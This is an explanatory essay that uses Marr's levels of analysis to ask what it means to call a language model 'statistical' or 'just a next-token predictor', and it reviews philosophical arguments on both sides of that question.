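# Whether calling a language model "statistical" says how it works

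## Language models, Marr's three levels and the meanings of "statistical"

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks made of simple arithmetic units with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on enormous amounts of text sets the values of these weights. People often describe such systems as "just statistics" or "glorified autocomplete", or say that they "just predict the next word". These phrases are deflationary labels, meaning that speakers use them to deny that a system has some richer capacity, such as reasoning or understanding. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, collects many of these labels and notes that several began as narrow analogies and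 only later grew into accounts of everything a language model is or could be.

Someone who calls a language model "statistical" may be referring to the text it learned from, the score that training improved, the probabilities it outputs, or the steps the network takes to compute them, and it is often unclear which. Distinguishing these requires some knowledge of how a language model works and a way to separate descriptions of what a machine does from descriptions of how it does it.

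### From a piece of text to the next token

A language model works on tokens. Many tokens are whole words, while others are parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a sentence with "acquisition, justification, and understanding", which is six tokens, including two commas. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it. A large model's vocabulary typically has 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026).

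Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. This is called next-token prediction, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a candidate token and returns a number between 0 and 1. After "Yesterday, the weather", a good model puts most of the probability on "was". The last few words are enough for that prediction, but others depend on earlier text. *Generalization Bounds* gives the example of a story that opens in a nearby bar. A model that used only the latest words would no longer have that setting as context, and might write that the characters were served a three-course menu.

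After the network produces the list of probabilities, ordinary code picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Because of random drawing, the same probabilities can lead to different answers. The code adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop and shows that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it.

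The weights behind those probabilities come first from pretraining. A training program feeds the network stretches of existing text. At each position, it computes a penalty (cross-entropy) that grows as the probability the network gave to the actual next token shrinks. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a very large body of text. The quantity that training adjusts a network to improve, here the penalty, is called the training objective. Nobody writes a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers into the network, so whatever methods it ends up with result from these small adjustments.

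*Words as Difference Makers* points out that the size of the penalty follows an almost law-like pattern as the network, the data and the computing power grow. Developers can use such a pattern to forecast how well a larger model will predict, even if they don't know how it will work internally.

A pretrained model continues documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on signals derived from human raters' preferences. Many developers also reward correct results, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. Lin stresses that fine-tuning on instructions and preferences changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral core. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they are no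 longer estimates of how a typical web page would continue.

Most people never use the network on its own either. They use a product in which other software gives the model instructions, search results and tools. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The tools were added around the same predictor, so "it predicts the next token" would have been equally true with or without them.

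### Marr's cash register

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced the problem of distinguishing what the brain does from how it does it. In *Vision*, published in 1982, after his death, he argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He introduced the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

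The computational level covers what a device does and why that is the right thing to do. Marr explains why a cash register adds, rather than multiplies, by appealing to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. It is a theorem that these conditions define addition. This explanation applies to any correct cash register, regardless of how the machine calculates the total.

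That belongs to the algorithmic level, which covers how numbers are represented and the steps for adding them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and adding is easy in the first two systems but awkward in the third. With Arabic numerals, the register can use the method taught in school: add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds 9, then repeat one place to the left.

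The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears in an old cash register or chips in a new one.

The same problem can be solved by different methods. A cash register can add prices in base ten, carrying digits, or it can convert them to binary, add them and convert the result back. If the shop has few enough prices, the register could even look up each sum in a stored table of every pair of amounts. A customer who saw only the receipts could not tell which method the register used. A single method can also run on different machines. Marr observes that a child who adds two numbers from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in a cash register. He also mentions a working computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran the more or less standard algorithm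 for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

Marr called the three levels only loosely coupled. The choice of algorithm depends partly on the task and partly on the hardware, but many options remain at each level. So knowing one level narrows the options at the next without determining which one is used.

Further evidence can settle which algorithm a system uses. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. They concluded, mainly from perceptual experiments, that the brain does not use the first and uses something roughly like the second. The cash registers also fail differently. If someone enters a price that is missing from the stored table, the table register stops while the carrying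 register goes on adding.

Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* describes four levels rather than three. The extra level lies between algorithm and hardware, where an algorithm becomes committed to "particular mechanisms". In that scheme, "mechanism" refers to something close to the hardware. In debates about language models, it more often means the internal procedure that leads from input to output, which belongs to the algorithmic level. That meaning is more useful for asking how a model works.

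In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's three levels to language models. They place the training objective, next-token prediction, at the computational level, the network's representations and processes at the algorithmic level, and its artificial neurons and the circuits they form at the implementation level. They also point out that programmers wrote the algorithms of older, rule-based AI programs and could read them, whereas a language model acquires its algorithms in training and researchers have to find out afterwards what they are.

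How to sort the parts of a trained network into levels is open to dispute, but even a rough sorting can clear up an argument. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) discusses the complaint that a program which learned to play Atari games doesn't "really" know what a ball or a paddle is. One version of the complaint is about the goal, since the program was trained to improve its score, not to discover objects. Another is about the neural network, whose way of encoding the screen may be poorly suited to representing separate objects. The two versions call for different answers, and a critic who means one may well get the answer to the other. The same confusion can easily arise when someone says that a language model is "just statistics".

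### What a system does, how it does it, and what shaped it

In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7, no matter who or what does the adding. A procedure is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output, and many different procedures can compute the same function. Marr complained that early AI research had not taken seriously the difference between "what a program did and how it did it".

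Marr's best example is Noam Chomsky's transformational grammar, which specified what the grammatical analysis of an English sentence should be, but not how anyone works it out. Marr thought the theory had confused many people because its "transformations" look like computing steps. The computer scientist Terry Winograd, for one, criticised it because it could not be made to run on a computer. The verb "predict" may well cause the same confusion today, because it sounds like a step that a machine performs. In the definition of a language model, it only names the relation between input and output.

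What shaped a system is also distinct from how the system works now. Ku and colleagues compare the training objective to the evolutionary pressures on an organism. Aerodynamics constrains anything that flies and explains a lot about birds, but biologists still had to watch birds to learn which species flap and which soar. A language model's training objective is known unusually well because people wrote it down. It stops acting on the model when training ends. The weights are then fixed, and when a chatbot answers a question, there is no "true" next token to compare its output with and no penalty to reduce. The objective may have strongly influenced the procedure the model now uses, but it is not a step in that procedure.

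### Five things that "statistical" can describe

Before neural networks took over, researchers used n-gram models, where an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Such a model stores counts of how often each short sequence occurred in its training text. To predict the next word, it looks up what followed the last few words and turns the counts into probabilities. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, put the usual window at five words or fewer and mention an English model with 1.8 trillion n-grams. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* calls these models "purely statistical", which seems right in every sense of the word. The data are samples of text, the counts fit those samples, the output is a set of probabilities, the function follows the frequencies, and the procedure is to look frequencies up. A neural network can have some of these properties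 without the others, so each needs its own check.

A language model learns from regularities in text that statistics can describe. For example, "was" follows "the weather" far more often than "whale" does. A model trained this way could still learn something other than these surface regularities. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to the inference that a model trained on strings can only represent strings. They compare it to concluding that people, who learn language from sound, can only represent patterns of sound.

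The training objective is statistical too, at least in pretraining, where the penalty measures how well the network's probabilities fit a body of text. Bender and colleagues include this objective in their definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings. That description is incomplete for a present-day chatbot, because the objective in post-training can be correctness. A correct proof can then earn the full reward even if no human author would have been likely to write it.

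"Statistical" can also describe the form of the output. Every language model outputs probabilities, before and after post-training, but nearly any sort of process can produce probabilities. Weather services announce a 70 per cent chance of rain after running physical simulations of the atmosphere. Futrell and Mahowald's example is the probabilistic context-free grammar, a fully hierarchical set of rules that builds a sentence out of phrases within phrases and attaches a probability to each rule.

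The function that the network has learned pairs each possible text with a list of probabilities. Calling this function statistical is a claim about its content, that the probabilities follow the frequencies with which people write one thing after another. An observer can test this claim from outside, but only up to a point, because most texts of any length have never occurred before. No frequency exists for what follows them, so the function has to give probabilities that counting could not supply. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* says that the advantage of neural networks over n-gram models is that they can give probabilities for sequences that were absent from the training text.

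That leaves the internal procedure, the steps between input and output. If the phrase "statistical procedure" is to exclude anything, it would mean a procedure that reaches its answer by combining stored information about which tokens tend to occur together. It would exclude a procedure that works out the sum, the grammatical structure or the state of the chessboard. That a network multiplies and adds numbers is a fact about its implementation. It would be equally true of a network that did sums by carrying digits, so it doesn't show which kind of procedure a network uses.

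Suppose a model completes "48 + 27 =" with "75", and somebody says, "It gets its sums right by statistics." Whether this is true depends on which of the five things the comment describes.

| What "statistical" describes | What the comment then claims | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned from text in which some sums turn up more often than others | Yes |
| Training objective | Training raised the probability of whatever token came next in the text | Yes for pretraining; a reward for correct sums is another kind of objective |
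| Form of the output | The network gives "75" a high probability and the other tokens low ones | Yes |
| Function learned | The answers follow the frequency of sums in text, common mistakes included | It varies by model; if rare and new sums come out right as well, "addition" describes the function better |
| Internal procedure | The network gets to "75" from associations between tokens, with no step that adds | Nobody can say without evidence about the steps |

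Careful writers also mix up these rows. *Six misconceptions* attacks deflationary slogans, yet Lin grants that "at the mechanistic level" current models are next-token predictors produced by training on cross-entropy. That treats the form of the output and the training objective as mechanism. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studies patterns in model-generated text, addresses the objection that such patterns are unsurprising because a model only ever produces plausible continuations. It makes the good point that next-token prediction doesn't explain why a pattern has its particular shape, or why three models with different training should diverge on it. But it too allows that next-token prediction "explains a mechanism".

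People who call a language model "just statistics" are right in one sense. Its outer loop computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers wrote that code, so anyone can check that it works this way. But the loop doesn't specify how the network gets from the text to the probabilities, and the dispute over "just statistics" is about that part. Similarly, a cash register's outer loop takes in a price, updates the total and waits for the next price, whether the machine adds by carrying digits or by consulting a table.

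### Form without meaning

People who call language models statistical often add that the models handle words without understanding what the words mean. This is a sixth claim, with its own history.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things outside language that a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. In their notation, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where the expression *e* can evoke the intent *i*. Text supplies a model with only the first member of each pair, so they conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn the relation, even in principle.

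The phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. (Stochastic means governed by chance.) Most of the paper is about whether language models can be too big. It cites an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also discusses datasets too large for anyone to document and the prejudices they contain, and warns that research effort is being wasted on benchmark scores. The phrase comes up in a discussion of why readers find meaning in machine-made text. Bender and colleagues argue there that the reader supplies the coherence of such text, since it was produced without communicative intent.

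The famous sentence describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probabilistic information about how they combine, and "without any reference to meaning". The claim about meaning rests on the argument about form and intent. The claim about stitching concerns procedure and needs separate evidence. The closest the paper comes to providing it is a reference to experiments in which models did well on tests of understanding by picking up accidental cues in the questions. Those experiments are evidence about the models and tasks studied, and they cannot show that every later network works by stitching.

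Bender has kept the scope of the "stochastic parrot" metaphor fairly narrow. In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), she explained it as a way to warn computer users that the system reproduces patterns from its training data, that the reader supplies the meaning, and that it is easy to be fooled. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a set of questions and answers from 2026, she calls the phrase one of several attempts to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to synthesize text. She rejects the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot" and says she has never said it. By then others were using the phrase in their own ways, and Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, describes it as an increasingly contested analogy.

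The claim about meaning is independent of the claim about statistical procedure. Bender and Koller accept evidence that large models learn some grammatical structure, such as the agreement of English verbs with their subjects, and their argument does not depend on denying it. A network could follow grammatical rules perfectly and still, on their definition, have no access to intents. Conversely, a machine could do nothing but count how often words occur together with objects in front of a camera. Its procedure would be as statistical as any, but its words would have some connection to the world. So evidence that a model computes something richer than co-occurrence would not refute Bender and Koller, and proving them right about meaning would not show what steps the network takes.

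Three of the statistical descriptions of a pretrained language model are easy to confirm: it learned from samples of text, its training rewarded accurate prediction, and it outputs probabilities. A fourth, that the function it computes follows the frequencies of human writing, may be close to true over a wide range of inputs. As the cash register example shows, two machines that print identical receipts can work in entirely different ways, which is a reason to doubt that any of these descriptions reveals the model's internal steps. But they may still tell us something about those steps, because Marr's levels are loosely coupled and training on prediction might heavily favour some procedures over others.

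## The philosophical arguments over "just statistics"

People who call a language model "just statistics" usually want to draw a conclusion from that description. Some conclude that the model cannot reason or understand anything. Others conclude that there is nothing left to find out about how it works, because the engineers who built it already know. "Statistical" can describe several things, and whether either conclusion follows depends on which one the speaker means.

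### The Redescription Fallacy

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, have a name for the most common version of this reasoning, the Redescription Fallacy. Written out, it looks like this:

1. A language model's operations are merely statistical calculations (or linear algebra, or next-token predictions).
2. Therefore, a language model cannot have capacity X.

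X might be reasoning, or a grasp of grammar. Millière and Buckner are discussing whether a language model could be a good scientific model of X in people, but critics reason the same way about whether the language model itself has X.

The conclusion needs another premise, that nothing made up of statistical calculations can have X. Millière and Buckner show that this premise needs support by applying the same inference to other things. By that reasoning, a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and brain activity can't amount to thinking because it is a collection of neural firings. Both conclusions are false, even though the descriptions of the piano and the brain are accurate.

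The examples show that the inference is unreliable, but they don't support the view that language models reason. "Hammers striking strings" also describes a piano when a cat walks across the keys. Harmony depends on which hammers strike and when, which the description leaves out. For language models, Millière and Buckner think the question is whether the calculations, suitably organised, can carry out the same processes as the mind.

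Critics can sometimes supply the missing premise. For example, some n-gram models predict each word from only the previous four. If a detective story names the murderer on page 1 and the name is needed again on page 300, such a model can get it right only by luck, because the name is not among those four words. Here, "it only counts five-word sequences" does rule out a capacity, because it describes what information the model can use.

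In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine now known as Blockhead. A large team of researchers has stored a sensible reply to everything a judge could ask, and the machine finds the right reply and prints it. Blockhead behaves like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, because it only retrieves what someone else worked out.

Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that language models are Blockheads. Experiments have shown that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. A large model's training text may well include the questions people later test it on, along with the answers. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, a default that stands until evidence overturns it. Animal psychologists similarly try to explain a clever performance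 by reflexes or simple conditioning before they credit the animal with reasoning. Millière and Buckner think the evidence does overturn the hypothesis for large language models, which can copy long passages but can also blend patterns into new text.

A null hypothesis has to be something that could turn out false. "The model looks up stored answers" could be false, but "the model multiplies matrices" would be true however the network got its answers. People who say "just statistics" often switch between these two meanings, which makes the damning claim about stored answers seem as undeniable as the one about matrices.

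In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner connect the fallacy to what counts as an explanation. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. One could write a whole language model as a single gigantic mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner say this description alone would be useless for explaining what the network does in a particular context.

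"Useless" goes a little far, because anyone with the function could calculate every output and what would happen if some number in the middle were different. But researchers have to intervene to find out which of the function's billions of numbers matter for a given answer, and what they contribute. On the account of causation that Millière and Buckner use, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stayed fixed. Saying that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't identify any such causes inside the network.

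### Why stop at "predictor"?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, attack the same slogan from another side. If a critic wants the most hard-nosed description available, why call the system a predictor of words at all? It does linear algebra on arrays of numbers, so the critic could call it just a number cruncher. Nobody is tempted to say this. Their challenge comes to the following:

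1. A language model is a number cruncher.
2. Critics who call it "just a next-token predictor" accept this and still think that "predictor" is correct.
3. So a true description at a lower level doesn't make a higher-level description false.
4. So "it predicts tokens" doesn't, by itself, make "it answers questions" or "it gives advice" false.

This seems right as far as it goes, but a critic could still argue for stopping at prediction because engineers trained the network to predict tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this training makes the network more than a number cruncher, but they argue that the same reasoning also supports describing it at levels above prediction.

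Their argument relies on the idea that a thing's function, in the sense of what it is for rather than the mathematical sense, is what people designed it to do, and that this can change. Play-Doh went on sale as a wallpaper cleaner, but children began playing with it and the manufacturer responded by adding colours and moulds, so it became a toy. The company behind WD-40 developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it to lubricate hinges, but the basic product has stayed much the same, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer.

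They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. After pretraining, developers further adjust the weights so that the model answers questions, gives advice and takes an agreeable tone. On this view, the model has acquired new functions, so the description "just a next-token predictor" is out of date.

The argument is a good answer to the claim that the original training objective fixes what a chatbot is for, but it has no bearing on the chatbot's internal procedure. Suppose that two laboratories ended up with the same weights, one by training on text alone and the other by training on text and then on human preferences. By this account of function, one network would be a mere predictor and the other an adviser, even though both would process any given prompt in identical steps. The household examples have the same limitation, since whether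 WD-40 will loosen a hinge depends on its chemistry, not on the company's intentions.

Grzankowski and colleagues' other argument is about explanation. They compare "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made popular. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. They object that this misses the organisation of whole genomes. Some "selfish" genetic elements spread by copying themselves even when this disrupts the genome they belong to. To understand such a case, a biologist has to follow selection among both the elements and the genomes. David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and succeed or fail in it.

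In the comparison, tokens correspond to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs to interactors. Describing how a model produces text one token at a time leaves out how the finished text coheres. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The baseball system is good on who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. Both systems predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference between them.

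A defender of "just statistics" can reply that the two systems differ because they learned from different text, which is itself a statistical explanation. The example shows that the training objective alone explains little, but it doesn't show that an explanation has to go beyond the objective and the data.

Grzankowski and colleagues also point to a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning: a successful response gains weight, much as a successful type gains a larger share of a population. The comparison fits post-training on rewards better than pretraining, which doesn't involve trying out tokens and rewarding the successful ones. Even where it fits, the similarity is evidence about how a system came to be and doesn't settle what steps the system now takes.

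The paper describes a language model as not only a next-token predictor but also a "token network mapping device" that has learned complex associations among tokens. Many people who say "just statistics" would readily accept this description. The paper makes a good case that one system can be both a "question answerer" and a "next-token predictor", but it gives no reason to think that the system's procedure is anything other than statistical.

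They distinguish their target from the "stochastic parrot" claim because neither label implies the other. A mechanism that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

### What Shanahan meant by "just"

Grzankowski and colleagues took their main example of the slogan from Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, who had written that a great many tasks demanding intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that readers had mistaken his advice about words for metaphysics, and that "cast as" would have been a better choice than "reduced to". He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which looks at how people use a word instead of asking what a thing ultimately is. When Shanahan writes that language models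 do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a language model where it would be for a person.

How appropriate it is depends on the system. Shanahan's scale starts with the "bare-bones" model, which is the network on its own. A simple chatbot is one step up, with other software that lets the network take turns with a user. Systems higher up can take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and the highest can control a robot or a character in a virtual world.

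Shanahan's test case is a pot that may or may not contain water. A person can go and look inside, then change their opinion based on what they see, but a text-only chatbot can't. Shanahan holds that the word "belief" is ordinarily used in situations like this, so applying it to a system requires less caution as the system gains more ways to find things out. An assistant that can look at a photograph of the pot already requires somewhat less caution than a text-only chatbot.

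None of this depends on whether the network's procedure is statistical. Two chatbots with the same camera and tools would rank equally high on the scale even if one looked up its answers and the other worked them out. Shanahan adds at the end that language models operate very differently from people "at a fundamental, mechanistic level", but that is a claim about procedure, and the discussion of pots and robots isn't evidence for it.

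### The case that nothing is hidden

Others think the whole search for a hidden procedure is misguided. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), who work at Radboud University Nijmegen, object to the common remark that nobody knows how neural networks work. Mysterianism is the idea that the human mind is beyond human understanding. Applying it to machines that people built is, in their view, "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

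1. People designed and built neural networks, so they know the networks' mechanistic structure.
2. They also know what the networks are for, and which mathematical function training asks them to approximate.
3. A system can behave in ways that nobody can predict or control without being a mystery. Pendulums and databases do so too.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to say that nobody understands how neural networks work, or to call them black boxes.

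This view has a lot in its favor. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Nobody suspects that the network contains an unknown ingredient. Physicists understand the double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, even though it soon swings in ways that nobody can forecast. Guest and colleagues also argue that the talk of mystery persists because "understanding" is not a technical term in these claims and because an air of mystery helps to sell AI.

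Guest and colleagues also argue from the parts of a neural network. An artificial neuron weights its inputs, adds them up and passes the total through a simple curve. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, does more or less the same thing. Guest and colleagues ask why researchers who understand one such unit would not understand thousands. They regard neural networks as very powerful statistical models that can therefore provide only correlations.

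A small calculation shows that a single unit cannot do some things that several units together can. Suppose a unit should switch on when exactly one of two inputs, *x* and *y*, is on. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit switches on when *ax* + *by* + *c* is greater than zero, for some choice of the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *c* cannot be greater than zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* are both greater than zero, and so is their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*. Since *c* is zero or negative, *a* + *b* + *c* must be greater than zero as well. But that is the total when both inputs are on and the unit should stay off, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* works.

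Three units can easily detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. An "either" unit switches on when at least one input is on, and a "both" unit switches on when both are. An output unit then switches on when "either" is on and "both" is off. Each unit is as simple as before, but connecting them this way makes the task possible. Anyone can see the method in a minute with three units, but nobody can read it off billions of weights that a training program has set.

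*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) agrees that a single artificial neuron does nothing mysterious. It notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons could perform every logical function. The paper concludes that researchers can no longer, in practice, use studies of small networks to predict which abilities will emerge as networks grow. Guest and colleagues, however, deny that being unable to predict a system means failing to understand it.

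Their answer works for the pendulum but not for networks. Once physicists have the equations of a double pendulum, they don't need to ask which method it uses, because it doesn't use one. A network that completes sums could be using any of several methods, and knowing the arithmetic of its units doesn't reveal which.

A factory could assemble cash registers from programmable chips and have a machine adjust the chips until the receipts come out right. The engineers would know every chip and know that the register is supposed to add, but they might still not know whether a particular register carries digits or looks up sums in a table. In Marr's terms, they would know the top and bottom levels but not the one in between. Even their knowledge of the top level would be uncertain, because the register might compute a slightly different function from the one they asked for.

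The three-unit network counts against the claim that networks can provide only correlations. Somebody can set its weights by hand, with no data, so that it carries out a rule of logic. A training program could arrive at the same weights from examples. The network would follow identical steps in both cases, so neither the arithmetic nor the learning from data makes a procedure correlational. The example shows that a network can contain such a rule, but not that any language model does. Someone might yet show that training on text produces only correlational procedures, but that doesn't follow from the fact that language models are neural networks.

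Guest and colleagues also liken networks to databases, which only store data. On this view, the part people don't understand is the data inside, which may be compressed. But somebody wrote the procedure that finds the data in a database. Compression can also take very different forms. If a shop has 1,000 different prices, a table listing the sum of every pair needs a million entries, whereas a short routine for adding gives the same sums and any others. In a sense, both store the same facts. So saying that a network holds compressed data leaves open how the network compresses the data and retrieves it.

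Guest and colleagues are right to reject the further step from "we don't know how it works" to "it might have a mind". Not knowing how a procedure works is no evidence that it is a clever one, since it could turn out to be a lookup table.

### True at the wrong level

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) thinks that "pattern matching" accurately describes what training rewards but leaves out the system that training produced. He compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has its particular tributaries or why it carved one valley rather than another.

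The comparison is good, partly because gravity does explain a fair amount about rivers, such as why they run downhill. Kelly likewise grants that the training objective explains many features of language models, including some of their typical mistakes. But the objective leaves open how the models work at the algorithmic level.

He then criticises the three main accounts of what language models are. Engineers treat them as sequence models and are right about the objective, but don't explain the structures that researchers keep finding inside. Those researchers describe circuits, one behaviour at a time, but even a complete set of circuits would not explain how the model works as a whole. Philosophers and cognitive scientists who see something like a mind have trouble explaining why a capability can disappear when someone rephrases the task.

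Kelly proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression". Training preserves patterns that recur across many texts and loses the connection between a particular statement and the evidence behind it. A model can therefore write "as the 2019 trial found" even if there was no such trial, because scientists often write phrases like that.

This is a useful account of what survives training and what doesn't, but it is less clear that it describes the algorithmic level, which Kelly says is missing. ZIP files and JPEG images are both compressed, but by very different methods, so "compression" is closer to the name of a task than of a method. Kelly seems aware of the gap, since he compares his position to Sadi Carnot's, who worked out what a theory of heat engines would have to explain before physicists had the theory.

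### Does Marr's scheme fit a trained network?

Most of these objections to "just statistics" rely on Marr's levels, or something like them, so it matters whether the levels apply. One difficulty is that a language model involves two systems, the training program and the network it produces. Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that earlier attempts to apply Marr's levels to machine learning were about the training program. For example, Hamrick and Mohamed used the algorithmic level for how the Atari-playing program learned, which is different from how the trained network chooses its moves.

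| Marr's level | Training program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that reduce the penalty for poor predictions | Give a probability to each possible next token, or perhaps, after post-training, produce a helpful or correct answer |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent: change each weight a little in the direction that reduces the penalty | Whatever representations and steps training has produced |
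| Implementation | The software and chips that do the training | The units, the weights and the chips that run them |

Engineers can describe the training program at every level of analysis, because they wrote it. They can say very little about the trained network at the algorithmic level until someone investigates it. Davies and Khakzar point out that without a way to interpret the network, the levels apply to it only trivially. One can say that its representations are lists of numbers and that its algorithm is to run the network, but this is true of every network.

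The table also shows why it is questionable to place next-token prediction at the computational level of the network, as Ku and colleagues do. Next-token prediction is the objective of the training program, and it is only a hypothesis that the finished network solves the same problem. The hypothesis is plausible for a pretrained model that predicts text very well, but less plausible for a model that developers have since rewarded for correct proofs. It is enough for Ku and colleagues, because they use the objective to predict how a model will behave and then test the prediction.

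Authors also disagree about how to classify circuits. Ku and colleagues count them as implementation, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat finding them as a way of discovering algorithms. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it makes "ley" more likely as the next token, because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in the text.

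Both choices make sense. "Find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it" is an algorithm, and saying which components of a particular network carry it out describes its implementation. The discovery of a circuit usually provides both. The boundary can also shift further down, since Hamrick and Mohamed allow an implementation to be either physical or in software. To a chip designer, the network's multiplications are themselves a task, which different chips can perform in different ways. Because the levels depend on where one starts, it is hard to say definitively which one a circuit belongs to, but this doesn't affect the difference between what a system computes and the steps by which it does so.

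The word "mechanistic" causes more confusion than the levels do. For Guest and colleagues, a network's mechanistic structure is the design its engineers gave it. Grzankowski and colleagues call next-token prediction the "mechanistic method" that puts sentences together, and Lin uses the word in much the same way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of trained networks, use the word differently. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defines the field's aim as causal, falsifiable explanations of the model. Someone can know the mechanism in Guest and colleagues' sense, or in Lin's, without having any such explanation. Much of the dispute about whether "we know the mechanism" seems to come from this double meaning.

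### The same quarrel in the 1980s

Psychologists argued over which level of explanation neural networks belong to long before large language models existed. In 1985, James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of human memory in which each memory is spread over many connections. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent replied that this was a claim about implementation. He argued that psychological experiments test theories at the computational level, so they couldn't show whether memories are spread out in this way. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that their model belonged to the algorithmic level, which Broadbent had left out. Experiments can test claims at that level, which are about how people represent and process information.

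Three years later, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned the question of levels into a dilemma for neural networks. They held that thought works on symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. That would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the dilemma, a neural network that lacks such structure fails to account for thought, while one that has it merely implements a system of symbols and rules, so it is the theory of symbols and rules that explains thought.

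Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized neural networks, but their dilemma is compatible with a network carrying out rules. It therefore doesn't support the inference that a procedure must be statistical because a neural network runs it. Anyone who claims that a particular network lacks the structure to carry out rules needs evidence about that network.

Some of that evidence has since changed. In one test, called SCAN, a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then has to translate combinations that were not in its training examples. Early networks did poorly. Later, transformers, the design behind today's language models, reached good to perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests, in some cases after changes to the design or the training data. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial tasks.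 It then recombined what it had learned with about the same accuracy as people, and made similar mistakes.

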